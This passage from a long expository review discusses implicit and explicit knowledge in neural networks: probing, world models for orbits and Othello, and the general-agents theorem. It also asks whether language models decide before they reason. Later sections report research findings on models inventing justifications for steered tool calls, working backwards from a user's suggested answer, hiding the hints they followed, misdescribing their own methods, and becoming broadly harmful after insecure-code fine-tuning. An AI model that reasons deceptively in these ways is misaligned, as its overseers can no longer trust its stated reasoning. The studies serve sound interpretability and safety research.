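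The same thing happened with photographs of faces. After two million training steps, a network still could not reliably produce a woman in a hat on request, because its training pictures had not included any. Adjusting its internal representation produced such pictures from around 500,000 steps.

Park and colleagues changed the networks' internal state to bring out an ability, whereas Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, used probes to read answers. He trained small language models on tasks such as arithmetic and saved copies throughout training. He counted a task as learned when the model got at least half of the problems right in three consecutive saved copies, and then looked at the copy just before that point. The table compares the model's answers with what a probe could read from its final layer, for the smallest and largest models he probed.

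| Task | Smallest: whole answers right | Smallest: characters the probe got right | Largest: whole answers right | Largest: characters the probe got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing five digits | 2% | 83% | 0% | 77% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 43% | 75% | 48% | 84% |
| Finding remainders | 46% | 79% | 50% | 82% |
| Comparing two numbers | 49% | 94% | 46% | 96% |

The gaps may look larger than they are because the two measures are different. The model had to get the whole answer right, while the probe got credit for each character. A model that gets each digit of a three-digit sum right 75% of the time, with independent errors, will get the whole sum right only 0.75³ ≈ 42% of the time, almost exactly what the smallest model scored on addition. Billa notes that a probe for comparing numbers does well even on an untrained network, so that row is little evidence of what the model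 has learned.

The other rows are harder to dismiss. Remainders have at most two digits, so the scoring explains less of the gap. At 77% accuracy per digit, we would expect the largest model to get about 27% of five-digit reversals right, but it got none. It had learned the task by the next saved copy, 100 training steps later, so this comparison alone doesn't show a long delay. Billa also reports a gap of about 49,000 steps in a much larger language model, between a change in the overall shape of its activations and its success at a logic task. He did not show that the model held the answers during that time.

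Park and colleagues' result is the stronger of the two because the altered networks produced the right pictures. Like the gradual build-up of a mechanism for modular addition and the mice that knew which tone meant water, it counts against the view that behaviour always comes first, because it shows that a network can have much of what a skill requires before it shows the skill.

At that stage the network has implicit knowledge. Researchers can read it with a probe, or bring it out if they know which numbers to change, but the network cannot yet use it to answer an ordinary request. In the terms that Cleeremans and colleagues borrow, the knowledge is "in" the network but not yet available "to" it. A sceptic can therefore accept all of these results and still say that explicit models come later.

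In another experiment, Park and colleagues took the part of the finished network that interprets instructions and put it into copies from earlier in training. Copies from about the time the other methods began to work onward could then follow ordinary instructions. So the later part of training seems mainly to have connected the instructions to an ability the network already had. This resembles Karmiloff-Smith's idea that children first acquire a skill and then gain access to what it contains, except that here the access came before the network could perform well when asked. But following an instruction is only one use of the knowledge. To show that the knowledge had become explicit, researchers would have to find the network using it for a second task as well, and then check whether that happened before or after it had mastered the first.

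## Whether machines that predict and act well acquire theories of the world

A theory should help answer questions other than the ones it was learned from, so one way to look for a theory in a network is to train the network on one task and test it on another. In astronomy, for example, Johannes Kepler found early in the seventeenth century that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Astronomers could then predict where a planet would be but could not explain why it moved that way. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation later explained the ellipses and also applied to tides and falling apples.

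### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would discover Newton's laws by itself. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and trained the network to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems its predictions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that the planets had stopped moving.

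The researchers then fine-tuned the network to give the force on a planet. By Newton's law, this depends only on the two masses and the distance r between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

They started with our solar system and supplied the true force for 1% of the observations. The network's answers for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to derive a force law from its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, all of them nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance.

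As a check, they tried a very simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities and copied the forces from the two most similar cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from this method's output in all five samples. The comparison favours the simple method, because the network had to infer the masses from the motion. But the network had the true force at two moments in every test system. Since the masses in a system don't change, it could have used those forces to work out the others from the distances alone.

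### The inductive bias probe

The network might have had special difficulty with forces, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the examples allow many. If a network has learned a world model, it should prefer generalisations that depend on the state of that world.

In one of their simpler cases, a walker moves along a row of five squares. The network reads a list of moves (left, right or stay), and the state is the square where the walker ends up. The researchers toss a coin for each square to label it 0 or 1. They take 100 lists of moves, give each the label of its final square, and fine-tune a copy of the network on them. For example, "right" and "right, left, right" both end on the second square, so they get the same label. The copy then labels lists it has not seen. The researchers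 repeat this 100 times, with new coin tosses and a fresh copy each time.

The coin tosses are arbitrary, so no single answer is correct, and the researchers look instead at the pattern across the 100 copies. If the network generalises by square, two lists that end on the same square should always get the same label, and two lists that end on different squares should often get different labels. The researchers score both tendencies from 0, which is no better than an uninformative guess, to 1, which is perfect. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 on the first and 0.92 on the second. A transformer, the type behind most language models, scored 0.48 and 0.68, although the move it gave the highest probability was always legal.

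For the orbits, the researchers replaced the coin tosses with random combinations of the masses, relative positions and velocities. The network's outputs were often similar for systems in very different states and different for systems in nearly the same state.

They also ran the probe on networks trained on Othello moves, like Othello-GPT, and these tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers fine-tuned one network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. The network had apparently kept the distinctions that its original task required and lost others.

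A network can score low on the probe and still have learned something it can use elsewhere. The researchers fine-tuned transformers to say which player had more discs on the board. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for one that started from scratch. Yet the one that started from scratch had done at least as well on the probe. So the trained network had information about the board that helped with a new question, even though it did not generally sort positions by their boards.

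### Why two observations can be better than a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed the result to how Vafa and colleagues had set up their network. They sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, and the network treated every bin as a separate token, like a word. At the start of training, such a network has no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned only a rough map of space, which would make it hard to work out distances and therefore forces.

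The first of their three changes was to give the network coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. This made small errors build up when the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, and planets soon crashed into the sun or flew away. So they also added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to handle imperfect input. With both changes and a context of 100 positions, the network predicted well, but its internal model was closer to Kepler's account of orbits than to Newton's. Linear probes could read the shape and orientation of each ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less precisely (about 0.9).

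The third change limited the network to the two latest positions. The probes could then read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less precisely (about 0.9).

Context length matters because it determines which methods can work. With a hundred points, a network can fit an ellipse and continue along it without working out what bends the path. Two points are not enough to fix an ellipse, but they do show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. If the time step Δt is short, Newton's laws then give approximately

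next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units where the acceleration at distance r is 1/r², and we record its position every 0.2 units of time. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). If it carried on in a straight line at the same speed, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull moves it inwards by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. The two positions give everything in the formula except the acceleration, so the network has to learn how the pull depends on the planet's position.

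The networks with longer contexts predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training a network only to predict well can therefore favour a good description over an explanation.

The two-position network still lacks much of Newton's theory. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the sun's pull at a given distance was the same in every system, whereas Vafa and colleagues' stars varied tenfold in mass. A star's mass cannot be inferred from two positions, so the network would have needed at least a third to predict those orbits. Liu and colleagues also chose a context of two because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. Their evidence comes from probes, so they acknowledge that the network's knowledge of force is only implicit. They have not shown that it would use force on a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues had tested.

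The long-context network shows that excellent prediction does not automatically lead to a theory. The two-position network doesn't fit so well with the sceptical view that a theory, if one ever forms, must therefore come after the skill of predicting. If that network uses the force to predict, as the arithmetic suggests, its rule for the force must have formed along with the skill.

### What an agent's choices reveal

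An agent that has to achieve many different goals can ignore much less than a network that only has to predict the next observation. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that such an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works. This contradicts Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour needs no model.

In this framework, an environment has a finite number of states and actions. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. The agent can see which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can eventually reach any state from any other.

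A goal is a requirement that the agent reach some state or take some action now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can also combine several such requirements, either in order or as alternatives. The depth of a goal is the number of requirements in its longest sequence, so "fetch the key, then open the door, then switch on the light" has a depth of three.

Regret measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If its regret is at most δ, its chance of achieving any goal up to a certain depth is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible agent succeeds 90% of the time and δ is 0.2, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

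A simple example shows how the reconstruction works. A robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time, and an outsider wants to find this number only by giving the robot goals and watching what it does first. The outsider sets a goal that the robot can meet in two ways. It can ring a bell and then succeed if the door opens at most k times in its next ten pushes, or it can flash a lamp and then succeed if the door opens more than k times. The robot must choose before it pushes, so its first action shows which result is more likely.

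| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Lamp |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Lamp |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Bell |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Bell |

The best possible robot switches from the lamp to the bell when k reaches 7, so the outsider estimates the probability as 7/10. A worse robot may switch at the wrong point. If δ is 0.4, it could still flash the lamp at k = 7, because a 38% chance is just over 0.6 times a 62% chance. The outsider would then estimate it as 8/10. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and result, the outsider can recover a table of all the probabilities.

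If p is the true probability, p̂ the estimate and n the greatest depth at which the agent meets the standard, then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, because the robot has to take the first action and then, for each push, reach the door and get the right result. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most √(0.42 / 16), or about 0.16. More pushes lower this limit.

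| Pushes | Goal depth | Greatest error if δ = 0.2 | Greatest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

So even a robot that achieved only a tenth of the best possible success rate would reveal the probability quite precisely, provided it maintained that level on very deep goals. The bound is less informative about rare events. An error of 0.01 is small for something that happens 70% of the time but large for something that happens once in a thousand attempts. An agent can therefore be general in this sense and still know little about unlikely outcomes. This fits the point in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) that a world model need not capture every aspect of an environment.

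### Agents that care only about the next step

Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for agents whose goals concern only the next step. Such an agent can choose perfectly without anyone being able to infer any of the probabilities from its choices. Suppose two buttons are equally likely to turn on a light. The agent can press the same one whether the buttons work 1% or 99% of the time, because it only has to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to succeed. Brooks's view could still be right about agents like this. With a longer goal, however, the agent may have to compare courses of action that depend on the same probability in different ways, as the robot does when it chooses between the bell and the lamp.

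The researchers tried the procedure on agents in a small simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions. Because the agents were model-based by design, the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but it doesn't show that agents without a built-in model acquire one.

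*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that cannot fully see their surroundings. It also showed that much simpler goals are enough, each offering a choice between only two sequences of demands.

In the extension, an agent that sees nothing useful can still do as well as possible on these goals by choosing one of the two alternatives and then moving at random, since it has unlimited time. It needs the probabilities only to choose between the alternatives, and it may achieve its goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if agents also had to be quick.

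### An older theorem about regulators

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, made a similar claim about regulators, which are devices, such as thermostats, that keep a system steady. They proved less than their title claims, because the theorem covers only regulators that are both successful and as simple as possible. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out that this excludes many good regulators.

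Richens and colleagues object that the "model" in Conant and Ashby's proof is just a fixed rule for what to do in each state. Such a rule could prescribe the same action everywhere. If the best way to keep a boat in place is always to leave the anchor down, then that rule would count as a model of the sea. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* offers a new version that applies to every good regulator, but it too allows the model to be trivial. The newer theorem about general agents avoids this problem because the model it recovers can predict what happens next.

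### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a general agent's choices contain a model, but not that the agent ever consults one. Richens and colleagues say this themselves, though readers could easily misunderstand the title of another version of the paper, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). A robot might have a huge table that lists the right first action for every goal. Its model would be implicit, because an outsider could work out from the table how often the door opens, but the robot would have no separate record of this.

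In practice such a table would soon become too large to store. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 100 combinations of state and action, and a goal can be to reach any one of a chosen set of them. That gives 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, more than a million trillion trillion, even without counting goals that require the agent to do two things in a row. A compact model that works for all of them would take far less memory. This efficiency argument is a good reason to expect very general agents to have something like an explicit model, but it is not part of the proof, which needs only a small selection of goals.

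The theorem also leaves the timing largely open, because it describes an agent that is already competent. The information must be present by the time the agent can handle many deep goals, so an implicit model cannot arise after general competence, though an explicit one could.

A table of probabilities is not a theory either. Suppose an agent learns that pressing a button turns on a lamp and sounds an alarm at once. It can use this to achieve any goal involving the two without knowing whether the lamp sets off the alarm. But if someone removes the bulb, the agent needs to know this to predict whether the button will still sound the alarm. In earlier work, Richens and Everitt proved that agents able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a model of what causes what. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals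 in a familiar one. If so, agents probably come closer to a theory by adapting to changes in their world than by pursuing more goals in it.

### Three routes to a theory

A machine might arrive at a theory by acting, by predicting, or by reading what people have written.

An agent can learn what causes what by changing things and seeing what happens. But what it learns depends on its goals and may remain in a form that is useful only for choosing actions. The Sokoban agent, for example, may be able to use what it knows about boxes only to move them.

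Prediction can draw on far more data, because a system can learn from records of events it could never bring about, such as the motions of planets. The orbit experiments suggest that a system trained to predict tends to produce whatever description predicts best, and that researchers may have to limit its options to get an explanation. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 project by Lemos and colleagues that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on orbits, but its designers had supplied part of the theory by building Newton's laws of motion into the network.

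A language model can learn an explicit theory before it learns most of the behaviour that the theory might guide, which reverses the order the sceptic expects. Its first training is also a form of prediction, but much of what it predicts is text in which people state theories, argue for them and apply them. That text includes Newton's law in words and symbols, with worked examples, and the model learns from it before its developers train it to carry out tasks.

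A model that has read a theory may still fail to apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the size of the force at the rest. The models could certainly have recited Newton's law, and to apply it they needed to find only one constant for each solar system, but most of their answers were poor. The researchers had not told them that the numbers were forces, so they may have failed to recognise that the law applied. The test is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because it covered only five solar systems and newer models have since overtaken all three.

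### New theories as well as old ones

Mathematical results from 2026 show that language models can do more than repeat what they have read, as they must if they are to have a theory that people lack. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction. The model cannot have copied that construction from its training text. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI's manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems.

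A proof is explicit in the stronger sense, since it consists of statements that others can read and check. In mathematics, producing the proof is itself the success, so the proof doesn't describe an earlier one. The skill of finding it may still be implicit. A model can write a good proof without being able to say why it tried one construction and not another, as mathematicians often do.

It is less clear whether the model has formed a theory of the world. A proof establishes that something is true, but a theory has to help with further questions, so the model would have to use the idea behind its new construction on other problems. Mathematics also differs from the orbit task because a mathematician starts from exact definitions and can check each step, while a physicist has to guess a law from observations that many laws would fit. The model also began with a vast body of human mathematics.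 These results are therefore strong evidence that a system can extend explicit theories it has absorbed, but weaker evidence that it could form a theory from experience alone.

Researchers could test this by simulating planets under a law of gravity that nobody has written about. They could give a language model the orbits and ask it to predict new orbits and answer questions about forces. If the model stated the law and used it for both tasks, it could not have just remembered the answer. They could also check whether the model's predictions became accurate before or after it first stated the law.

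## Whether language models decide before they reason

Developers read a language model's chain of thought to find out why it did something. That works only if the reasoning helped produce the decision. If the model had settled on an answer before it began reasoning, the reasoning would be a post hoc explanation, like a split-brain patient's, even though it appears before the answer.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

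Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, sometimes settles on what it will write in advance, even though language models write one token at a time. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". Features are patterns of internal activity that each stand for a recognisable concept, and those for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line.

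When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green" that no longer rhymed. These changes worked only when made at the line break. The planned word also affected the words before it. In a sample of 25 poems, Claude ended the line with the added word 70% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team had set out to show that Claude does not plan ahead.

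Claude may not plan every rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

Smaller models seem to plan less. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that a model plans a word only if an internal representation of it both causes the word to appear later and shapes the text before it. They tested this on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" rather than "a" because "accountant" comes next. Only models with at least 14 billion weights did this consistently. Suppressing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, so the planned word affected the word before it. When the same models completed couplets, they often identified a rhyme early but rarely wrote the line to lead up to it.

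Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion weights and found no sign of a plan at the line break. In one test, Jacopin replaced all the activity there with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin could affect the rhyme by changing the activity just before the model wrote the word. Two other studies fit the idea that larger models plan more. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes at the line break predict the rhyme, and that their advantage over probes one step later is greater in larger models. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that steering at the line break can change the rhyme in some open models.

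### Choosing a tool before reasoning about it

In the rhyme example, Claude chose only a word and wrote no reasoning first. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they act. The models received a request and a list of tools, such as a weather service, and had to decide whether to call one. The researchers trained linear probes to predict this decision from the model's activations just before it wrote the first word of its reasoning.

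They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case in which the model went on to call a tool than to one in which it did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tested two models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. The AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations and above 0.95 in three. It fell soon after the reasoning began and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's prediction at the start matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

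These probes may not have detected a decision. If a user asks for the weather and the list of tools includes a weather service, anyone who reads the request can guess what the model will do. The activations might show only that a suitable tool is available, and the model would then use that information in its reasoning.

To test whether the signal affects the choice, the researchers took the average activations before "tool" choices and subtracted the average before "no tool" choices. They added this vector to the activations to push the model towards calling a tool, or subtracted it to push the model away. The table shows how often the choice flipped at the strongest settings.

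| Model and requests | Pushed away from calling a tool | Pushed towards calling a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%, but the lowest figure at these settings is 11%. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none of the choices, so the effect was not due to disturbing the model in general.

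In one example, a user asked Qwen to "play baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, Qwen replied that it could not play music. When steered towards a tool call, it wrote that the tool only changed the volume, but that the user might want the song played and the correct action was to set the volume to 100. In another example, a user wanted a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, and a tool for finding one was available. When steered away from using it, Qwen questioned whether it needed the name of the state, wrote almost three times as much reasoning, and asked the user for more details.

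Two other language models compared the reasoning with and without steering. They agreed on a description for 58 of the When2Call cases in which steering made Qwen call a tool. In 53 of them, Qwen had invented a fact, a default value or a wish of the user's to justify the call. Models invented support much less often when steering stopped them from calling a tool. Their reasoning more often showed long hesitation or a change of decision partway through.

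This is good evidence that a model can produce a convincing justification for a choice that something else pushed it into, much as people did when they explained choosing a photograph they had rejected. It's weaker evidence that the choice is normally settled before the reasoning starts. The researchers took their vector from activations before the reasoning, but they kept adding it while the model reasoned and answered, so the vector could have affected the choice at any point in that process.

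Another result suggests that the steering worked partly through the reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the strongest steering flipped only 18% to 29% of Qwen's choices, fewer in every comparison than with reasoning on. If the reasoning merely reported a settled choice, switching it off should have made little difference. However, answers with reasoning were longer and gave the steering more tokens to act on, which may explain some of the gap.

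### Explanations that do not match the computation

Models can also misdescribe their own methods without any steering. Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer at once. One path through the network estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens, which is the method taught in school.

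Lindsey and colleagues note that a model learns to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but learns to do them by a separate process that nobody explains to it. Claude's explanation resembles those of Nisbett and Wilson's participants, who drew on shared theories about what usually causes a choice. Claude gave this explanation after answering, so it cannot have affected the answer. Reasoning written before an answer can affect it, because the model reads its own text as it writes.

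Reasoning written before the answer can still be misleading. In another test, Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate unaided, and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked it out and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The researchers traced the 0.8 to the user's suggested answer and the upcoming multiplication by 5. When they changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning led to the new one. When the problem required the square root of 0.64, which Claude can calculate, it calculated the root correctly whatever the user suggested.

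Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for this kind of motivated reasoning on a larger scale. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. They counted the reasoning as motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, and kept only cases in which the reasoning did not mention the hint. Before the model had written anything, probes could predict with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82 whether it would switch. In a related test, such probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which was given all of the reasoning.

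Scores in that range suggest a tendency to follow the hint more than a settled decision. The probes might also have been detecting questions to which the models had no firm answer. The models followed hints least often on algebra problems and more often on common-sense questions.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested how accurately a probe could identify the hinted option at different points in the reasoning. In one of Qwen's middle layers, the probe was right 99% of the time at the start, close to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and 95% at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The drop makes it less likely that the model keeps the hinted option throughout and writes a defence of it, although the option may still have been represented in a form the probe could not read.

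### The word about to be written

A probe that scores highly near the end of the reasoning, just before the model writes its final answer, may simply be picking up the next word rather than a decision. For example, when a model working out which of five people took a key is about to write "Alice could not have done it", its activations must contain "Alice" for it to write the name.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles in which it had to follow a chain of rules to pick one of several candidates. They studied cases where the model named a wrong candidate before the right one but still answered correctly. They trained two probes on the model's state just before it first named a wrong candidate, one to predict the name it was about to write and the other to predict its final answer.

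The first probe was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% expected by chance. The second was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% expected by chance. The results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta. The probe for the final answer was right 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before Qwen first wrote the answer in its conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before.

An exploratory test copied activations from the moment before Qwen named one candidate to the moment before it named another. Qwen then wrote the copied candidate's name in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without copying.

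But the pattern did not hold when Han and colleagues gave general-knowledge questions to Qwen3-8B. The final answer was easier to read than the next option the model would mention. The probe for the final answer was 62.8 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter, while the probe for the next mention was 23 points more accurate. The final answer was readable even before the model had mentioned any option. When the model answered wrongly, the final-answer probe usually predicted that wrong answer, so it was not just detecting the correct one.

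The two experiments used different models, tasks, types of probe and positions in the text. A matched comparison failed because some probes did not train properly, so Han and colleagues cannot say what reversed the result. They recommend testing any probe for the final answer against one for the next mention.

This objection affects some of the tool-calling results more than others. The next word may well explain the nearly perfect scores at the end of the reasoning. It cannot easily explain why a probe predicts the choice before the reasoning starts, because the next word is then the first word of the reasoning, and the tool call may be hundreds of tokens away.

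### Decisions that form during the reasoning

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found a choice that probes could hardly predict before the model reasoned. Qwen3-8B followed a conversation among several people and had to decide whether to speak up, for example to correct a mistake, or stay silent. Before it reasoned, the probes predicted its choice with an AUROC of 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 that a classifier achieved from the text alone. After it reasoned, their AUROC was 0.976.

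The later figure may again reflect the word the model was about to write, or a conclusion it had already stated in its reasoning. The earlier figure is more informative. It suggests there was little sign of a decision beforehand beyond what could be inferred from the conversation, though a different probe might have found more.

The model also needed its reasoning to make a usable choice. Without it, the model spoke up at almost every opportunity and scored 0.096 out of 1 on F1, compared with 0.536 with reasoning. To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, Mendi and Bent compared the model's decisions after the first half of its reasoning with its decisions after the same amount of neutral filler. The real reasoning brought the model's choices modestly but reliably closer to those it made with its full reasoning.

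Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned a version of the model to choose directly. It scored 0.620 without any reasoning, so a model can decide early or late on the same task, depending on how developers train it.

Puzzles that a model can solve only by writing out its reasoning give the clearest evidence against early decisions. On Han and colleagues' puzzles, Llama was right 17.8% of the time when it answered directly, no better than chance, and 51.1% of the time when it reasoned first. So on at least a third of the puzzles, it must have reached a correct answer that it would not have given at the start. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the puzzles with written reasoning, although a probe could not predict the answer better than chance before the reasoning began.

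Writing more might help a model by giving it more time to compute, whatever the words say. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, tested whether the words matter in models that control vehicles and robots. When they kept the camera image the same but replaced the model's reasoning with incorrect reasoning, the model's F1 score on navigation decisions fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. This shows that the model was using the text, but not how often its own reasoning changes what it would otherwise have decided.

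Reasoning before acting helped weaker models but was useless or harmful for stronger ones. Models did better when Lin and colleagues trained them to choose the action first and explain it afterwards. These models learned from explanations during training, but could act on what they saw without relying on a written description that might be wrong. The two kinds of model also differed in training, so the order of writing may not explain all of the improvement.

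### When the decision comes early

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often reasoning changes a model's answer. They stopped a model after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer immediately. They ignored changes in the answer that lasted only a sentence or two.

The title reflects the paper's overall result for Qwen3-4B, whose answer changed in only 32% of cases. When it did change, the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change, but the average varied widely between tasks.

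| Task | Qwen3-4B's answer never changed | Range across all the models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98.8% | 96–100% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 59–73% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 63–100% |
| Problems with a numerical answer | 23.5% | 13–38% |

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied tool calls, which are close to the task in the top row, so their results are a poor guide to reasoning in general. On numerical problems, most answers changed at least once after the model began to reason.

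An answer that never changes may still have been open to revision, with the rest of the reasoning serving as a check that happened to find no mistake. But such checks seem to have mattered little in these tests, since stopping Qwen3-4B early saved about 500 tokens per question and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

Together, the studies suggest that a model tends to decide early when it can choose without working anything out. This may be because the request makes the choice obvious, as it often does with tools, or because developers have trained the model to answer directly. Reasoning affects the answer more when the answer depends on intermediate results. Mirtaheri and Belkin note that written reasoning gives a model a larger workspace. A network can do only a fixed amount of computation before it produces each token, but it can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step.

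A simple way to test whether a model decides before it reasons is to compare its accuracy with and without written reasoning. If accuracy is the same, the model could have settled on its answer beforehand. If written reasoning raises accuracy from chance to well above it, much of that reasoning can't be post-hoc justification.

Even on a hard problem, a model's reasoning may not be genuine if the model cannot carry out the steps. Claude could not calculate the cosine of 23,423, even by writing out its working, so it worked backwards from the number the user had suggested.

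## What language models know about their own trained behaviour

A model's reasoning can at best explain a single answer. Developers also want to know a model's general tendencies, such as whether it takes risks or gives in when a user objects. Training usually produces these tendencies through examples and rewards, without any text describing them. Researchers can therefore train a behaviour into a model, check that the model has learned it, and then ask the model what it does.

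### Habits that nobody described to the model

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to take risks with money. For example, a model had to choose between a small certain reward and a 50% chance of a larger one, and the answer given in training was the gamble. The models afterwards called themselves risk-seeking, although nobody had trained them to describe this pattern. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used the same set-up, with questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" Models trained to write insecure code could also say that their code was insecure.

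Self-descriptions can also change back when the behaviour does. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) used a known side effect of fine-tuning, in which a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful in general. They fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions. They then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers or secure code.

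At each stage, they scored the models' replies to 320 provocative prompts and asked the models to rate themselves on scales such as good to evil. In one of the four rating methods, the model rated itself indirectly by answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait. The table gives averages across the three sizes, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Before any fine-tuning, both scores were below 0.1.

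| Fine-tuning data | Stage | Harmfulness of replies | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | After the bad examples | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Trivia | After the corrected examples | 0.43 | 0.14 |
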